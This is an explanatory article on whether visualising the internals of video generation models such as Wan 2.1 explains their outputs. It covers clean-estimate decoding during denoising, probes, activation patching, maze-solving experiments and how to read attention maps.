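# Interpretability of video generation models: can visualising their internal representations explain their decisions?

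## What is inside a video generation model, and what would explain its decisions?

A video generation model consists of one or more neural networks that turn a text prompt, a still image or both into a video clip. Most current generators are video diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody decides what any one of them stands for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and much of their work on video models is visual. They decode half-finished videos, plot attention maps, or highlight the regions that mattered for a word. Whether such pictures explain why a model produced one video and not another depends on what happens during generation and on what counts as an explanation.

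### One generation, from prompt to clip

Wan 2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good example because anyone can download it and its technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes each part: a text encoder, an autoencoder and the transformer.

The text encoder is a language network that splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The prompt has often been rewritten before it reaches the encoder. Users tend to write a line, while the training captions ran to a paragraph, so Wan's developers have a language model rewrite the prompt first. In one of their examples, the user asks for a motor-boat chasing dolphins, and the rewritten prompt includes a driver who wears a life jacket and a safety helmet. An explanation of why the finished video contains a helmet therefore has to start with the rewriting step, before the video model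 runs.

The autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the video latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Wan's autoencoder shrinks time by a factor of 4 and height and width by a factor of 8 each, and keeps 16 numbers at each grid position. When the user gives only a text prompt, there is no video to compress, so the software fills a grid of the right shape with random numbers, or noise, which a seed makes repeatable. When the user also supplies a first frame, the encoder compresses that frame and the transformer receives the result along with the noise.

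The transformer then processes the whole grid, typically about 50 times. Each pass is one denoising step that removes part of the noise everywhere in the grid, so the first and last seconds of the clip form at the same time. After the last pass, the decoder turns the clean grid into frames.

The network learns how to remove noise through a training method with the name flow matching. The software takes the clean latent of a real video, x0, draws a grid of pure noise of the same shape, x1, and mixes the two:

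x_s = (1 − s)·x0 + s·x1

Here s is the noise level, from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. The network receives x_s, s and the prompt, and predicts the velocity, x1 − x0, which is the rate at which x_s changes as s increases. Its training error is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the mixture this way, and *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) also defines the velocity as noise minus clean latent. The *Wan* report uses x1 for the data and x0 for the noise, so its velocity has the opposite sign.

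If the clean value at one position in the grid is 2 and the noise value is −1, then at s = 0.75 the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting 0.75 times the velocity from the mixture gives −0.25 + 2.25 = 2, the clean value. During generation there is no clean value to calculate the velocity from, so the network predicts it. The software moves the grid a short way against the predicted velocity, and the network predicts again from the new values. Subtracting s times the predicted velocity at any step gives the clean estimate, x̂0, which is the model's prediction at that step of the finished latent. The steps must be short because at high noise many different clean videos could have produced the same x_s, and training on squared error pushes the prediction towards their average.

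Wan also amplifies the prompt's influence. At each step the transformer runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software multiplies the difference between the two predicted velocities. *DSAQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing video models, uses a factor of 5 for the small version of Wan 2.1.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Before its first layer, the transformer cuts the latent into patches one latent frame deep and two positions high and wide. Each patch becomes a video token, which covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. For example, a clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels lasts about five seconds at 16 frames per second. The autoencoder compresses the first frame by itself and the other 80 in groups of four, which makes 21 latent frames. Each latent frame has 60 by 104 positions, which are grouped into 30 by 52 tokens. This gives 1,560 tokens per latent frame and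 32,760 for the whole clip. *VideoMLA* (2026), a paper on the memory needs of such models, uses the same figures.

A layer is one block of the transformer, and the small Wan 2.1 has 30 of them in a row. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, and each layer in this model outputs 1,536 of them per token. Every layer also receives the noise level through a small network that adjusts the activations, so a token's activations at a given layer differ at every denoising step.

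| Quantity | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values in the clip | 81 × 480 × 832 × 3 | 97,044,480 |
| Numbers in the video latent | 21 × 60 × 104 × 16 | 2,096,640 |
| Video tokens | 21 × 30 × 52 | 32,760 |
| Activations leaving one layer | 32,760 × 1,536 | 50,319,360 |
| Weights in one attention map | 32,760 × 32,760 | 1,073,217,600 |

The layer outputs alone total about 75 billion numbers over 30 layers and 50 steps, and the extra pass without the prompt doubles that.

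Tokens exchange information through attention. A layer has several attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies a token's activations by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value, all of them short lists of numbers. With the lists for all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

as in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The product QKᵀ scores every token's query against every token's key. The number d is the length of a key, and dividing by √d stops long keys from producing scores so large that learning nearly stalls. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1; scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become roughly 0.88 and 0.12. The head then takes the average of the values with these weights. The table of weights is the attention map, and it records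 how much each token draws on every other token in that head.

In Wan, video tokens first draw on one another (self-attention) and then on the text tokens (cross-attention). *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, in which text and video tokens sit in one sequence. In both designs every frame can draw on every other, including later ones, so nobody can follow the model's computation by reading the clip from its first frame to its last. In most language models, a word can draw only on what came before it.

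Writers in this literature use "latent" for two different things. The video latent is the autoencoder's compressed version of a video. It has 64 numbers per token in Wan, and the decoder can turn it into pictures at any point. The transformer's activations, which people also call latent representations, have 1,536 numbers per token and no decoder, so any picture of them depends on someone's choice of how to draw them. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) keep the two separate in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*. They try to read physical properties from the activations and, as a baseline, from the noisy video latent that went in, so that they can tell what the transformer has added.

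### What counts as a decision

An image classifier's decision is a score, such as 0.9 for "dog", and one can ask which pixels raised it. A video model has no such output. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to finding the attention heads behind an object's motion, because it is hard to find a component of the predicted velocity that measures how an object moves, whereas a language model outputs tokens with explicit meanings. The paper therefore scores only the part of the latent that the object occupies.

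So the person asking the question has to specify which decision they want explained. We can define a decision, without implying deliberation, as a measurable property of the finished video that could have been different with another seed or prompt.

In the experiments of Newman and colleagues, an elf has to cross a grid to reach a gift without falling into frozen lakes. The decision is the elf's route, which a tracking program extracts from the video, and different seeds often give different routes through the same maze. In the examples from Wang and colleagues, the decisions include which diamond gets circled and which shelf a plant ends up on. For Kneifl and colleagues, the decision is the direction in which a ball rolls. *ViDecide* (2026) uses a coarser measure, a strict test of whether the video obeys the prompt, in which a video scores 1 if it reaches the goal of the task through valid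 steps and 0 if it does not.

Reaching the gift and taking a particular route can be separate decisions within the same video. Two different routes may both reach the gift and score 1 for success, so an explanation of the success may not explain the choice of route. Newman and colleagues use success to compare ways of generating videos, and they use the route to find out when it becomes fixed.

Anyone with an open model's weights and the prompt, seed and settings can repeat the full computation behind a clip and get the same result, give or take rounding. But a record of 75 billion numbers is no use to a person. People want an explanation that is short but also faithful, meaning that it matches what actually caused the output, and these aims conflict. A full-HD screen has about two million pixels, so fitting a single attention map from the clip above onto it means combining roughly 500 weights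 into each pixel. Any visualisation leaves out nearly everything, but it can still be a good explanation if it keeps what made the model produce this video rather than the alternative.

### Displaying, decoding and intervening

Researchers have three ways of getting evidence about that, and the rolling ball will do as an example for all of them.

Researchers can visualise an internal quantity, such as the attention weights between the ball's tokens and the rest of the clip. This shows what the network computed, but not whether anything later depended on it.

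Researchers can also try to decode a property from the activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the property as a weighted sum of activations. Kneifl and colleagues rendered 200 videos of rolling balls in a physics simulator, which gave them the exact speed and direction of each ball. They added noise to the videos' latents, ran these through Wan 2.1 and two other models, and fitted probes on some of the videos to predict speed and direction in the rest. When a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information it predicts.

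Even when a probe can predict a property from a model's activations, the model may not use that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons for caution. The probe may be picking up something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech in language. (A video example might be a speed probe that responds to motion blur.) Or the probe may have found the property itself, but the later layers never use it.

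The direct test is to intervene by changing, swapping or deleting activations and checking whether the output changes. Kneifl and colleagues took the direction in activation space that their probe had found and added it during generation, which made the ball roll the other way. Adding a direction like this is called steering.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability methods using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which ranks questions about cause. Recording activations and probing them are on the lowest rung, association, so even a perfect probe no more shows a cause than a plot of the activations does. Swapping activations between runs (activation patching) and deleting components (ablation) are on the next rung, intervention. The top rung is for counterfactuals, which concern what a particular output would have been under some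 change. Video models are convenient for studying counterfactuals because a researcher who has saved the seed can rerun the same generation with one thing changed.

Wen and colleagues showed that intervening on a model can reveal more than visualising it. After drawing the attention maps of several models as pictures, they generated a video of a driving car with the small version of Wan 2.1 and put the self-attention maps from that run into a second run, whose prompt described a running dog. The result resembled the car video and kept its structure. Looking at the maps could not have established that they affect the scene this strongly. However, the experiment swapped whole maps, so it does not identify which of the billion weights in each map caused the effect.

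Interventions can also mislead. Altering activations may put the network in a state that never came up in training, and the video may change simply because the intervention broke something, so the choice of replacement matters. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* replaces the output of an attention head with its average over all positions in the latent, which is fairly gentle. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues (2026) corrupt the output of an entire layer with noise at every denoising step. They then measure the damage with a probe for physical plausibility, so their causal result depends on how accurate that probe is.

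The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Activation patching needs a new run for each component tested, and video models have many components and run slowly. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* therefore uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects with a linear approximation. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a strong claim about any one head would also need activation patching.

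### Which models outsiders can open

All three kinds of evidence require access to the network. Researchers have that access for models with open weights, whose developers have released the trained numbers for download. Wan 2.1 and 2.2, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo, LTX, Mochi and Open-Sora appear most often in interpretability papers. Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance are closed, so outsiders cannot examine their internals.

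Researchers can still change what goes into a model. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 18,384 videos, mostly from Veo 3 and its predecessor, and found that Veo 3 solves many small mazes. But in Google's interface, a language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, and the team, although it works at Google DeepMind, treated the two models as a "single black-box entity". For mazes, the team checked that a language model on its own could not reliably find the path. For a sudoku, they thought the language model had probably supplied the solution, but inputs and outputs alone cannot establish which model solved it.

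The selection of open video models has changed during 2026. In *映画制作の実用ツールとしてみた動画生成 / Seedance2.5かMiniMaxH3か?*, the programmer Ryo Shimizu (2026) says Alibaba lost the open-model community's trust when it withheld the weights of Wan versions after 2.2. The company Lightricks filled the gap with LTX-2.3. Its successor, LTX-2.5, has 22 billion parameters according to ComfyUI Wiki's *LTX-2.5* (2026), and LTX's own documentation describes it as a single diffusion transformer, the same general design as Wan.

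The Chinese company MiniMax then released H3. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*, the weights are public but two components are not. One handles 2K resolution. The other translates prompts and reference material into the structured format that the model works from, and its absence makes it harder to trace a video back to the user's words. Shimizu notes that the licence also rules out use in the EU, Britain, South Korea and the United States without a separate agreement, and many interpretability researchers work in those places.

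Open models can now compete with closed ones. In November 2026, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) counted at least one open model among the top three in blind ratings by people. The same month, the start-up Sand.ai released MAGI-2, a 480-billion-parameter model, and said it planned to publish the weights soon, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). By contrast, Google offers its new Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash through its apps and programming interface, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026).

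Interpretability research lags behind these models, sometimes on purpose. In October 2026, Kneifl and colleagues chose Wan 2.1 over its successor because the newer model divides its work among several expert networks, which would have complicated the comparison. Most of what people outside the companies know about the internals of video models therefore comes from Wan and a few of its contemporaries, and applying it to Veo or Gemini Omni is extrapolation. That extrapolation has some basis, since Wen and colleagues found similar attention patterns across different open models, though they also found one that appears consistently in Mochi and not at all in Wan.

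## Can we watch the model decide during denoising?

The transformer in a video model works on all the frames at once, so if the answer takes shape in some order, that order may run along the denoising steps. Wiedemer and colleagues, who showed that Veo 3 can solve mazes, compared its frames with the written steps a language model produces on the way to an answer, and called the process chain-of-frames. On this view, the solution unfolds as the clip plays, with each frame building on the previous move, and the finished video does look that way. The denoising steps aren't visible in the finished clip, but researchers can look at them by decoding the prediction the model makes at each step.

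### The clean estimate

Subtracting s times the velocity from a noisy latent takes the noise out, because the velocity v is x1 − x0:

x_s − s·v = (1 − s)·x0 + s·x1 − s·x1 + s·x0 = x0

Substituting the network's prediction for v gives the clean estimate x̂0, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into an ordinary clip.

Decoding x_s itself mostly shows the random numbers that the software drew at the start. In the maze experiments of Newman and colleagues, Wan 2.2 takes 40 steps with a "shift" of 5, which replaces an evenly spaced noise level u with s = 5u/(1 + 4u) so that more of the steps are at high noise. After 5 steps u is 0.875, so s is about 0.97 and the latent is still 97% noise. Decoding it directly would produce something like static. The clean estimate x̂0 from the same step shows a blurry elf and, usually, the route that the elf takes in the finished video. The network gets this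 estimate from a faint signal spread over a couple of million numbers, from the prompt and first frame, and from what it learned in training, so decoding x̂0 shows the model's contribution.

Wang and colleagues point out that generation never passes through x̂0 as a latent. The estimate still affects each step. With the simplest solver, a step from noise level s to a lower level s′ moves the latent a fraction (s − s′)/s of the way towards x̂0. At step 5 of the maze runs that is less than 1% of the way, after which the network makes a new estimate. The decoded clip therefore shows the direction in which the model is moving the latent at that step, without anyone having to train a probe or choose colours. It doesn't show how the transformer's layers produced the estimate, although probes can read some physical quantities from the activations at high noise.

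### Several answers in one clip

Wang and colleagues decoded clean estimates from Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2.3. Most of their pictures come from VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 fine-tuned on about a million synthetic puzzle videos. Early in denoising, the clips often contain several answers at once. A robot moves along both the upper and the lower route through a maze, and the upper one fades over the following denoising steps. A plant travels towards four different shelves before settling on one. Circles appear around two diamonds, then only around the correct one. Alternatives that occupy the same place overlap. Large and small circles appear together as candidates for the next item in a pattern, and an L-shaped block appears at every angle of its rotation.

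The team inspected 200 examples by hand and found such overlapping or parallel candidates in 72% of them. The others were mostly simpler tasks that went straight to one solution. The team argues from this that the model's reasoning runs along the denoising steps, and calls it chain-of-steps, as opposed to chain-of-frames. They compare it to a breadth-first search, in which a program follows all branches of a problem side by side and drops the ones that fail.

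*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decoded two further models and also found several candidates together in their early clean estimates. One model is Wan 2.2 again, fine-tuned on a larger puzzle collection. The other, SenseNova-U1, produces still images and text, and its early estimates show candidate paths drawn directly into the maze. This extends the observation beyond video, but the evidence consists of examples, with no count of how often the pattern occurs, and the paper shares several authors with the earlier one. It seems fairly safe to conclude that candidates appear together in early clean estimates, but whether they amount to a search is still an open question.

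### An average would look the same

The reason for doubt is that training on squared error pushes the prediction at high noise towards an average of the possible videos, weighted by probability. Two outcomes are enough to see this. Suppose that, given everything the network can make out from the noisy latent, the elf takes the upper route with probability 0.7 and the lower with probability 0.3. Take one number in the latent that is 1 if the elf passes along the upper route and 0 if it does not. A prediction m has an expected error of

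0.7·(1 − m)² + 0.3·(0 − m)²

which is smallest at m = 0.7. For a number that marks the lower route, the best prediction is 0.3. Since x_s is known, the average velocity corresponds to the average clean video, so x̂0 contains both routes, one at 70% strength and one at 30%. No search is needed for that.

The fading of one candidate needs no search either. Let a single number stand for the whole video, +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower, with the same probabilities, and let an ideal network always predict the exact average. For a seed whose noise value is −1, the weights in the clean estimate develop like this:

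| Noise level s | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The seed determines the route before the first step, because this kind of sampler adds no randomness later. To a viewer, these clean estimates would still look like a change of mind, with the upper route stronger at first, then both about equal, then the lower route stronger. Pure noise carries no information about the video, so the first estimate gives the upper route 0.7 and the lower route 0.3 for every seed. The 30% of seeds that lead to the lower route therefore all show a reversal.

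Real models depart from this ideal partly because the decoder is not linear, so the average of two latents does not decode exactly into the average of two clips. The software also amplifies the prompt's influence, by a factor of 3.5 in the runs of Newman and colleagues. If the upper and lower routes each have a weight of 0.5 without the prompt, and 0.7 and 0.3 with it, amplification gives the upper route a weight of 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the lower route −0.2. The lower route would then probably not show up. So the strength of a faint route is a poor guide to its probability, and a route missing from the picture may still be possible.

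Wang and colleagues argue that these candidates are not artefacts because they are coherent and fit the task, whereas blur and ghosting usually lack clear meaning. They also counted the distinct candidates visible at each step and found considerably more in the puzzle-trained VBVR-Wan2.2 than in general video models.

This answers the objection that the candidates are random smears, but it does little to rule out averaging, since an average of plausible solutions consists of plausible solutions. The higher count in the tuned model is also consistent with averaging. After training on a million puzzle videos, a network averages mostly over valid puzzle moves, while a general model must also allow for camera movements, new objects and many other changes, which blur together. Averaging also accounts for the paper's "perception before action" pattern, in which the first estimates show a car or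 a door standing still and motion appears only later. The car starts in the same position in every possible continuation, so it comes out sharp there, while its later positions differ and blur.

But averaging doesn't explain how the network identifies the plausible routes. To give weight to two open corridors and none to a wall, it has to process the maze somehow. If that involves anything like a search, the search could happen across the layers within a single denoising step, and the faint routes in the clean estimate would be its result.

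We could learn more by comparing how strongly each candidate shows with how often different seeds end there, and by erasing one candidate from the latent midway through denoising to see what happens to the rest. Similar tests have been run on models that draw a picture, read it back in and then continue. When Xu and colleagues removed the intermediate image from SenseNova-U1's input, its benchmark score fell from 0.638 to 0.099, while removing the intermediate text only lowered it to 0.533. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) removed the image from another image-and-text model, ThinkMorph, and found that the effect depended on the task. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2% on grid navigation, barely changed on four other benchmarks, and rose from 58.1% to 64.9% on a visual search test. A sensible-looking intermediate picture can thus be essential to a model on one task and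 useless on another, so each candidate in a video model's clean estimates needs to be tested before we can say whether it matters.

Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026) built on the idea anyway. In *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning*, they designed a model that first generates a coarse version of the video, deliberately left noisy so that it can hold several possible plans, and then generates finer versions. It solved 60.3% of their multi-step puzzles, against 34.2% for a model that finalises the clip piece by piece from the start. But the gain comes from a whole new architecture, and in the tests in *ViDecide* the same design was slower and less accurate than a model that takes just five denoising steps per segment of the video.

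### Noise at a step and noise at a frame

Wang and colleagues also intervened during denoising, either replacing the entire latent with fresh noise at a single step or replacing a single frame with noise at every step. Replacing the entire latent lowered VBVR-Wan2.2's score on VBVR-Bench, a set of visual puzzles, from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame lowered it much less. They take this as confirmation that the steps matter more than the frames.

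The comparison is uneven because the network can repair the damage from noise at a frame much more easily than the damage from noise at a step. VBVR-Wan2.2 generates around 100 frames, encoded as about 25 latent frames. Noise at a frame overwrites one latent frame at each of 50 steps, so in total it replaces twice as many numbers as noise at a step, which overwrites all 25 once. But at every step the other 24 latent frames remain intact, and attention lets the network rebuild the missing one from them, as the paper explains. Noise at a step erases everything the earlier steps achieved, and the network receives pure noise along with a noise level meant for a partly clean input. This would harm any diffusion model's output, whether or not the task required reasoning. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of recoverable information in both conditions, for instance by overwriting a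 random 1/25 of the tokens at one step, or all the frames after the first few at every step.

The same paper contains evidence that frames matter too. Cutting the clip to 17 frames lowered the score to 0.663, and cutting it to 5 lowered it to 0.619. A version that jumps directly from the input image to a final image scored 0.581. The paper describes the frames as a scratchpad, which is close to the chain-of-frames idea.

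They also tested a version of the model that combines the puzzle training with a speed-up method. It needs 4 steps instead of 50 and scored 0.605. In some tasks the candidates became hard to see, because the first step removed too much noise. The untuned Wan 2.2 scores 0.371, so the 4-step version keeps most of the gain from the puzzle training. One would expect a much larger loss if the model needed a long series of steps to explore and reject options.

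### Inside a single step

To see what happens within one denoising step, Wang and colleagues recorded the activations after each of the 40 layers of Wan 2.2. At each layer, they reduced the 5,120 numbers for each token to one, its energy, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They then arranged the energies by frame and position to make a heat map for each layer. In roughly the first ten layers, the background and the overall layout are bright. After that, the energy concentrates on the objects in the prompt, and in the middle layers most of the map is dark, with a few bright spots. In one puzzle about a network of nodes and paths, the bright area moves from the background to the whole network, then to the nodes, back to the whole network and finally to the starting node.

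These maps show token energy, which measures only how large the activations are. They are not attention maps, although the paper says that layers "attend" to things, and they don't show that the model is inspecting the puzzle. Two tokens with the same energy can contain completely different information, and a later layer may ignore a high-energy token and rely on a low-energy one. The middle layers also show a regular lattice, which the paper tentatively connects with spatial awareness, but it might come from cutting the latent into patches.

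Their layer swap is better evidence because it intervenes on the model's activations. The test scene has a blank background and two objects, for example a cat and a bicycle, and the model has to pick out one of them. The researchers ran the first denoising step for two versions of the scene, then repeated it with one layer's activations taken from the other version. Over ten pairs of objects and five seeds, swapping a single layer somewhere between about layer 15 and layer 35 was enough to flip the choice, while swaps in the early and final layers rarely did so. The middle layers therefore contain information that determines the choice at the very first step, when the latent is still pure noise. The result is narrow, since picking one of two objects on a blank background is much simpler than planning a route. The swap also replaces everything in the layer, so it does not isolate the activations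 that determine the choice.

The authors then used this finding to improve the model. They started three runs with different seeds, averaged the activations of layers 20 to 29 during the first step, and let generation continue. The score on VBVR-Bench rose from 0.685 to 0.716. Averaging over layers 0 to 9, or over all 40, gained almost nothing, which agrees with the layer swap. The number of seeds has a less regular effect:

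| Seeds averaged | Score on VBVR-Bench |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 0.675 |

The authors think averaging preserves more candidate solutions, but that too many interfere with one another. Averaging may also remove quirks of individual seeds, and some of the ups and downs may be chance. Fine-tuned versions of Wan 2.1 and LTX-2.3 gained only 0.01 to 0.02 on the same benchmark.

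### How early the route shows

Newman and colleagues used mazes to measure what Wang and colleagues judged by eye. For each square of the grid, they counted the pixels that differ from the background over the whole clip, which gave a small map of where the elf had been. They made one map from the clean estimate at each step and another from the finished video, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two. This is 1 when the movement has the same distribution over the squares and 0 when the maps have no squares in common. On 163 4-by-4 mazes, the average similarity was already 0.93 at step 5 of 40 and close to 1 by step 10.

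The 93% is an average similarity, so the route was not necessarily final in 93% of the mazes. The map also ignores the order in which the elf visits the squares. Even so, 93% is far higher than unrelated runs would give, since videos of the same maze from different seeds differed by 68% on the team's diversity measure. When the researchers added noise back to a clean estimate and let the model finish from there several times, the routes differed by at most 25%. They conclude that the initial noise largely encodes the route.

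That may hold only for models without special training on mazes. Lu and colleagues studied Wan-R1, a smaller Wan 2.2 model fine-tuned on maze videos, and had it generate clips in 8 steps instead of 50. In 69.4% of the mazes, the 8-step clip followed the same route as the 50-step clip from the same seed. It matched 50-step clips from other seeds just as often, and two 50-step clips from different seeds matched each other in 72.2%. The seed hardly mattered, probably because fine-tuning had concentrated nearly all the probability on one route per maze. A rough plan still appears within a few steps in Wan-R1, but it depends more on the maze than on the seed.

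Early clean estimates predict whether a run will succeed, which is the strongest evidence that they are informative. Newman and colleagues wrote a program that finds the moving elf in the estimate and scores the run by how close the elf gets to the gift, with a penalty for time spent in lakes, whose locations are given to the program. When comparing a run that later succeeds with one that later fails, the program scores the successful run higher at least 85% of the time on every grid size. One can therefore screen runs by starting many seeds, stopping each after 5 steps, and finishing only the promising ones. The compute needed for 10 complete videos is enough to look at 73 candidates. On 8 by 8 mazes, screening raised the success rate from 22.1% to 33.8% with the same amount of compute.

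Screening cannot help when none of the seeds contains a solution. The model reliably solved routes of up to 9 moves, but success dropped sharply at around 12 and was below 10% from 13 moves on. The number of lakes had almost no influence. The team suspects that a five-second clip is too short for the elf to walk further, so they chained clips, using the last frame of a good one as the first frame of the next. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, finishing every seed and keeping the best solved 7% of the mazes, screening solved 16%, and screening with chaining solved 67%. Screening with chaining took up to three times as much computation. Most of its gain came from chaining, so the result is stronger evidence about clip length than about early plans.

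The failures show that an early plan can break the rules. In some mazes the gift was very close to the elf but across a lake, and a safe detour took only 4 or 5 moves. The elf took the detour in only 6% of seeds, and in most of the others it walked into the lake. Where the detour took 8 moves, the gift often slid towards the elf instead. The clean estimate lets us predict such a failure after a few denoising steps, but it does not explain why the network favoured the straight line over the detour, because that has already happened by the time the route is visible.

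### Do later steps correct mistakes?

If the denoising steps were a process of reasoning, later steps should sometimes correct earlier errors. Wang and colleagues give examples where this seems to happen. In one, a rotated stack has the wrong number of cubes at the first step and the right number at the end. In another, the path of a bouncing ball narrows from four possible end points to the correct one.

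*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by decoding 117 clips from four open models at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40, and labelling what happened to the visible answer between consecutive checkpoints. The table gives the share of clips in per cent.

| Steps | Unreadable | Unchanged | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
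| 1 to 2 | 69.2 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 to 4 | 22.2 | 70.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 to 10 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 23.1 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| 20 to 40 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

With 117 clips, 0.9% is one clip. Across the whole study, two changes went from wrong to correct and five from correct to wrong, while between steps 4 and 20 about a quarter of the clips switched from one wrong answer to another in each interval. He and colleagues note that these models solve few of the tasks to begin with, so a random change of answer would usually produce another wrong one. The low rate of correction is therefore less damning than it looks, but it still means that nearly all the clips that ended up correct had been correct since their answers first became readable.

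The two papers conflict less than they seem to. At the first step, most clips are too blurred to contain a readable answer. He and colleagues put those clips in a separate category, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the wrong number of cubes at that step as an error that the model later corrects. If an early estimate is an average, it does not yet give any single answer, so the narrowing of four faint end points to one can be explained as a blur clearing, without self-correction.

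Training may affect whether a model revises its early answer. Xu and colleagues trained a small Wan 2.2 with reinforcement learning, rewarding videos that a program judged correct. In one example, the model has to supply the next colour in a sequence. Before this training, it showed blue within the first few of 30 steps and kept that wrong answer. Afterwards, it began with purple, changed at step 6 and finished on the correct pink. The overall benchmark score rose from 0.470 to 0.548, but the colour change is only one example, and we would need a count like that of He and colleagues to know whether it happens regularly.

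### Why the studies date the decision differently

These papers place the model's decision anywhere from the first tenth of denoising to about the middle. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* places the planning of motion in the first 10% of steps. Newman and colleagues find the route within the first 10 to 15% in both Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5. Training results in *ViDecide* also support an early decision. Of three versions of its model, the one trained most at high noise planned best on all four benchmarks, however the researchers spaced the steps during generation. But in He and colleagues' data, a quarter of the answers still changed between steps 10 and 20 of 40. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly noise at a given step disrupts the computation, and the effect peaked at steps 20 to 30 of 50.

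Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Newman and colleagues ask when the route becomes visible, while Wang and colleagues ask when a disturbance does the most harm. Noise at the first step does little more than change the seed, and the model has all its steps left to produce another solution. Noise halfway through destroys a nearly finished solution and leaves far fewer steps to build another. The harm can therefore peak late even if the route was visible much earlier. The decline in the effect after step 30 is harder to explain. If noise really replaces the whole latent, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, a clip that loses everything near the end should hardly recover.

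The tasks also differ. In a 4 by 4 maze, only the elf moves and it has few routes to choose from. On larger mazes, Newman and colleagues got better results by screening at step 10 or 15 than at step 5, because the route took longer to settle. VGI-Bench includes untying knots and sorting objects in realistic scenes, where many details can still change after the general course of events is clear.

Step numbers can't be compared between models without knowing the noise schedule. With the shift of 5 used in the maze experiments, the noise level is still 0.94 after 10 of the 40 steps and 0.83 after 20, so the first half of the steps covers only the noisiest sixth of the range. A model with a different shift, or with only 8 steps in total, reaches the same noise level at a different step. If the papers reported the noise level at which a route or an answer stops changing, readers could compare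 the timing directly.

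## What do attention maps show?

Decoding the clean estimate doesn't show how the transformer's layers produced it. Attention is an obvious place to look because video tokens exchange information only through it. An attention map is a table of numbers, so researchers can plot it without training anything.

### How to read one

Each row of the attention map represents a token that receives information, each column represents a token that supplies it, and a brighter point means a larger weight. The software lists the tokens frame by frame, and row by row within a frame. The five-second Wan 2.1 clip from earlier has 30 rows of 52 tokens in each latent frame. From any token, the patch to the right is one column away in the map, the patch below is 52 columns away, and the same spot in the next latent frame is 1,560 columns away.

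The most common pattern is a bright diagonal, which means that tokens attend mainly to nearby patches in their own frame. If the map is displayed 1,080 pixels high, each pixel covers about 30 tokens, so attention to the patches directly above and below merges into the diagonal. Fainter stripes run parallel to it, about 51 pixels apart, where tokens attend to the same spot in other frames. Wen and colleagues found that the stripes get weaker further from the diagonal, so frames that are far apart in time exchange less information.

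When a model puts text and video in one sequence, its attention maps have extra bands for the text along their edges. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (Nam, Son et al., 2025) divides such a map into four kinds of block, which show attention within a frame, between different frames, between text and frames, and within the text. The text bands are easy to miss because they are so thin. In the CogVideoX1.5 clips used in *Sparse-vDiT* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2025), 226 of 45,106 tokens are text, which is half a per cent of the map's width. Wan's self-attention maps have no text bands because its attention weights for text are in a separate cross-attention map.

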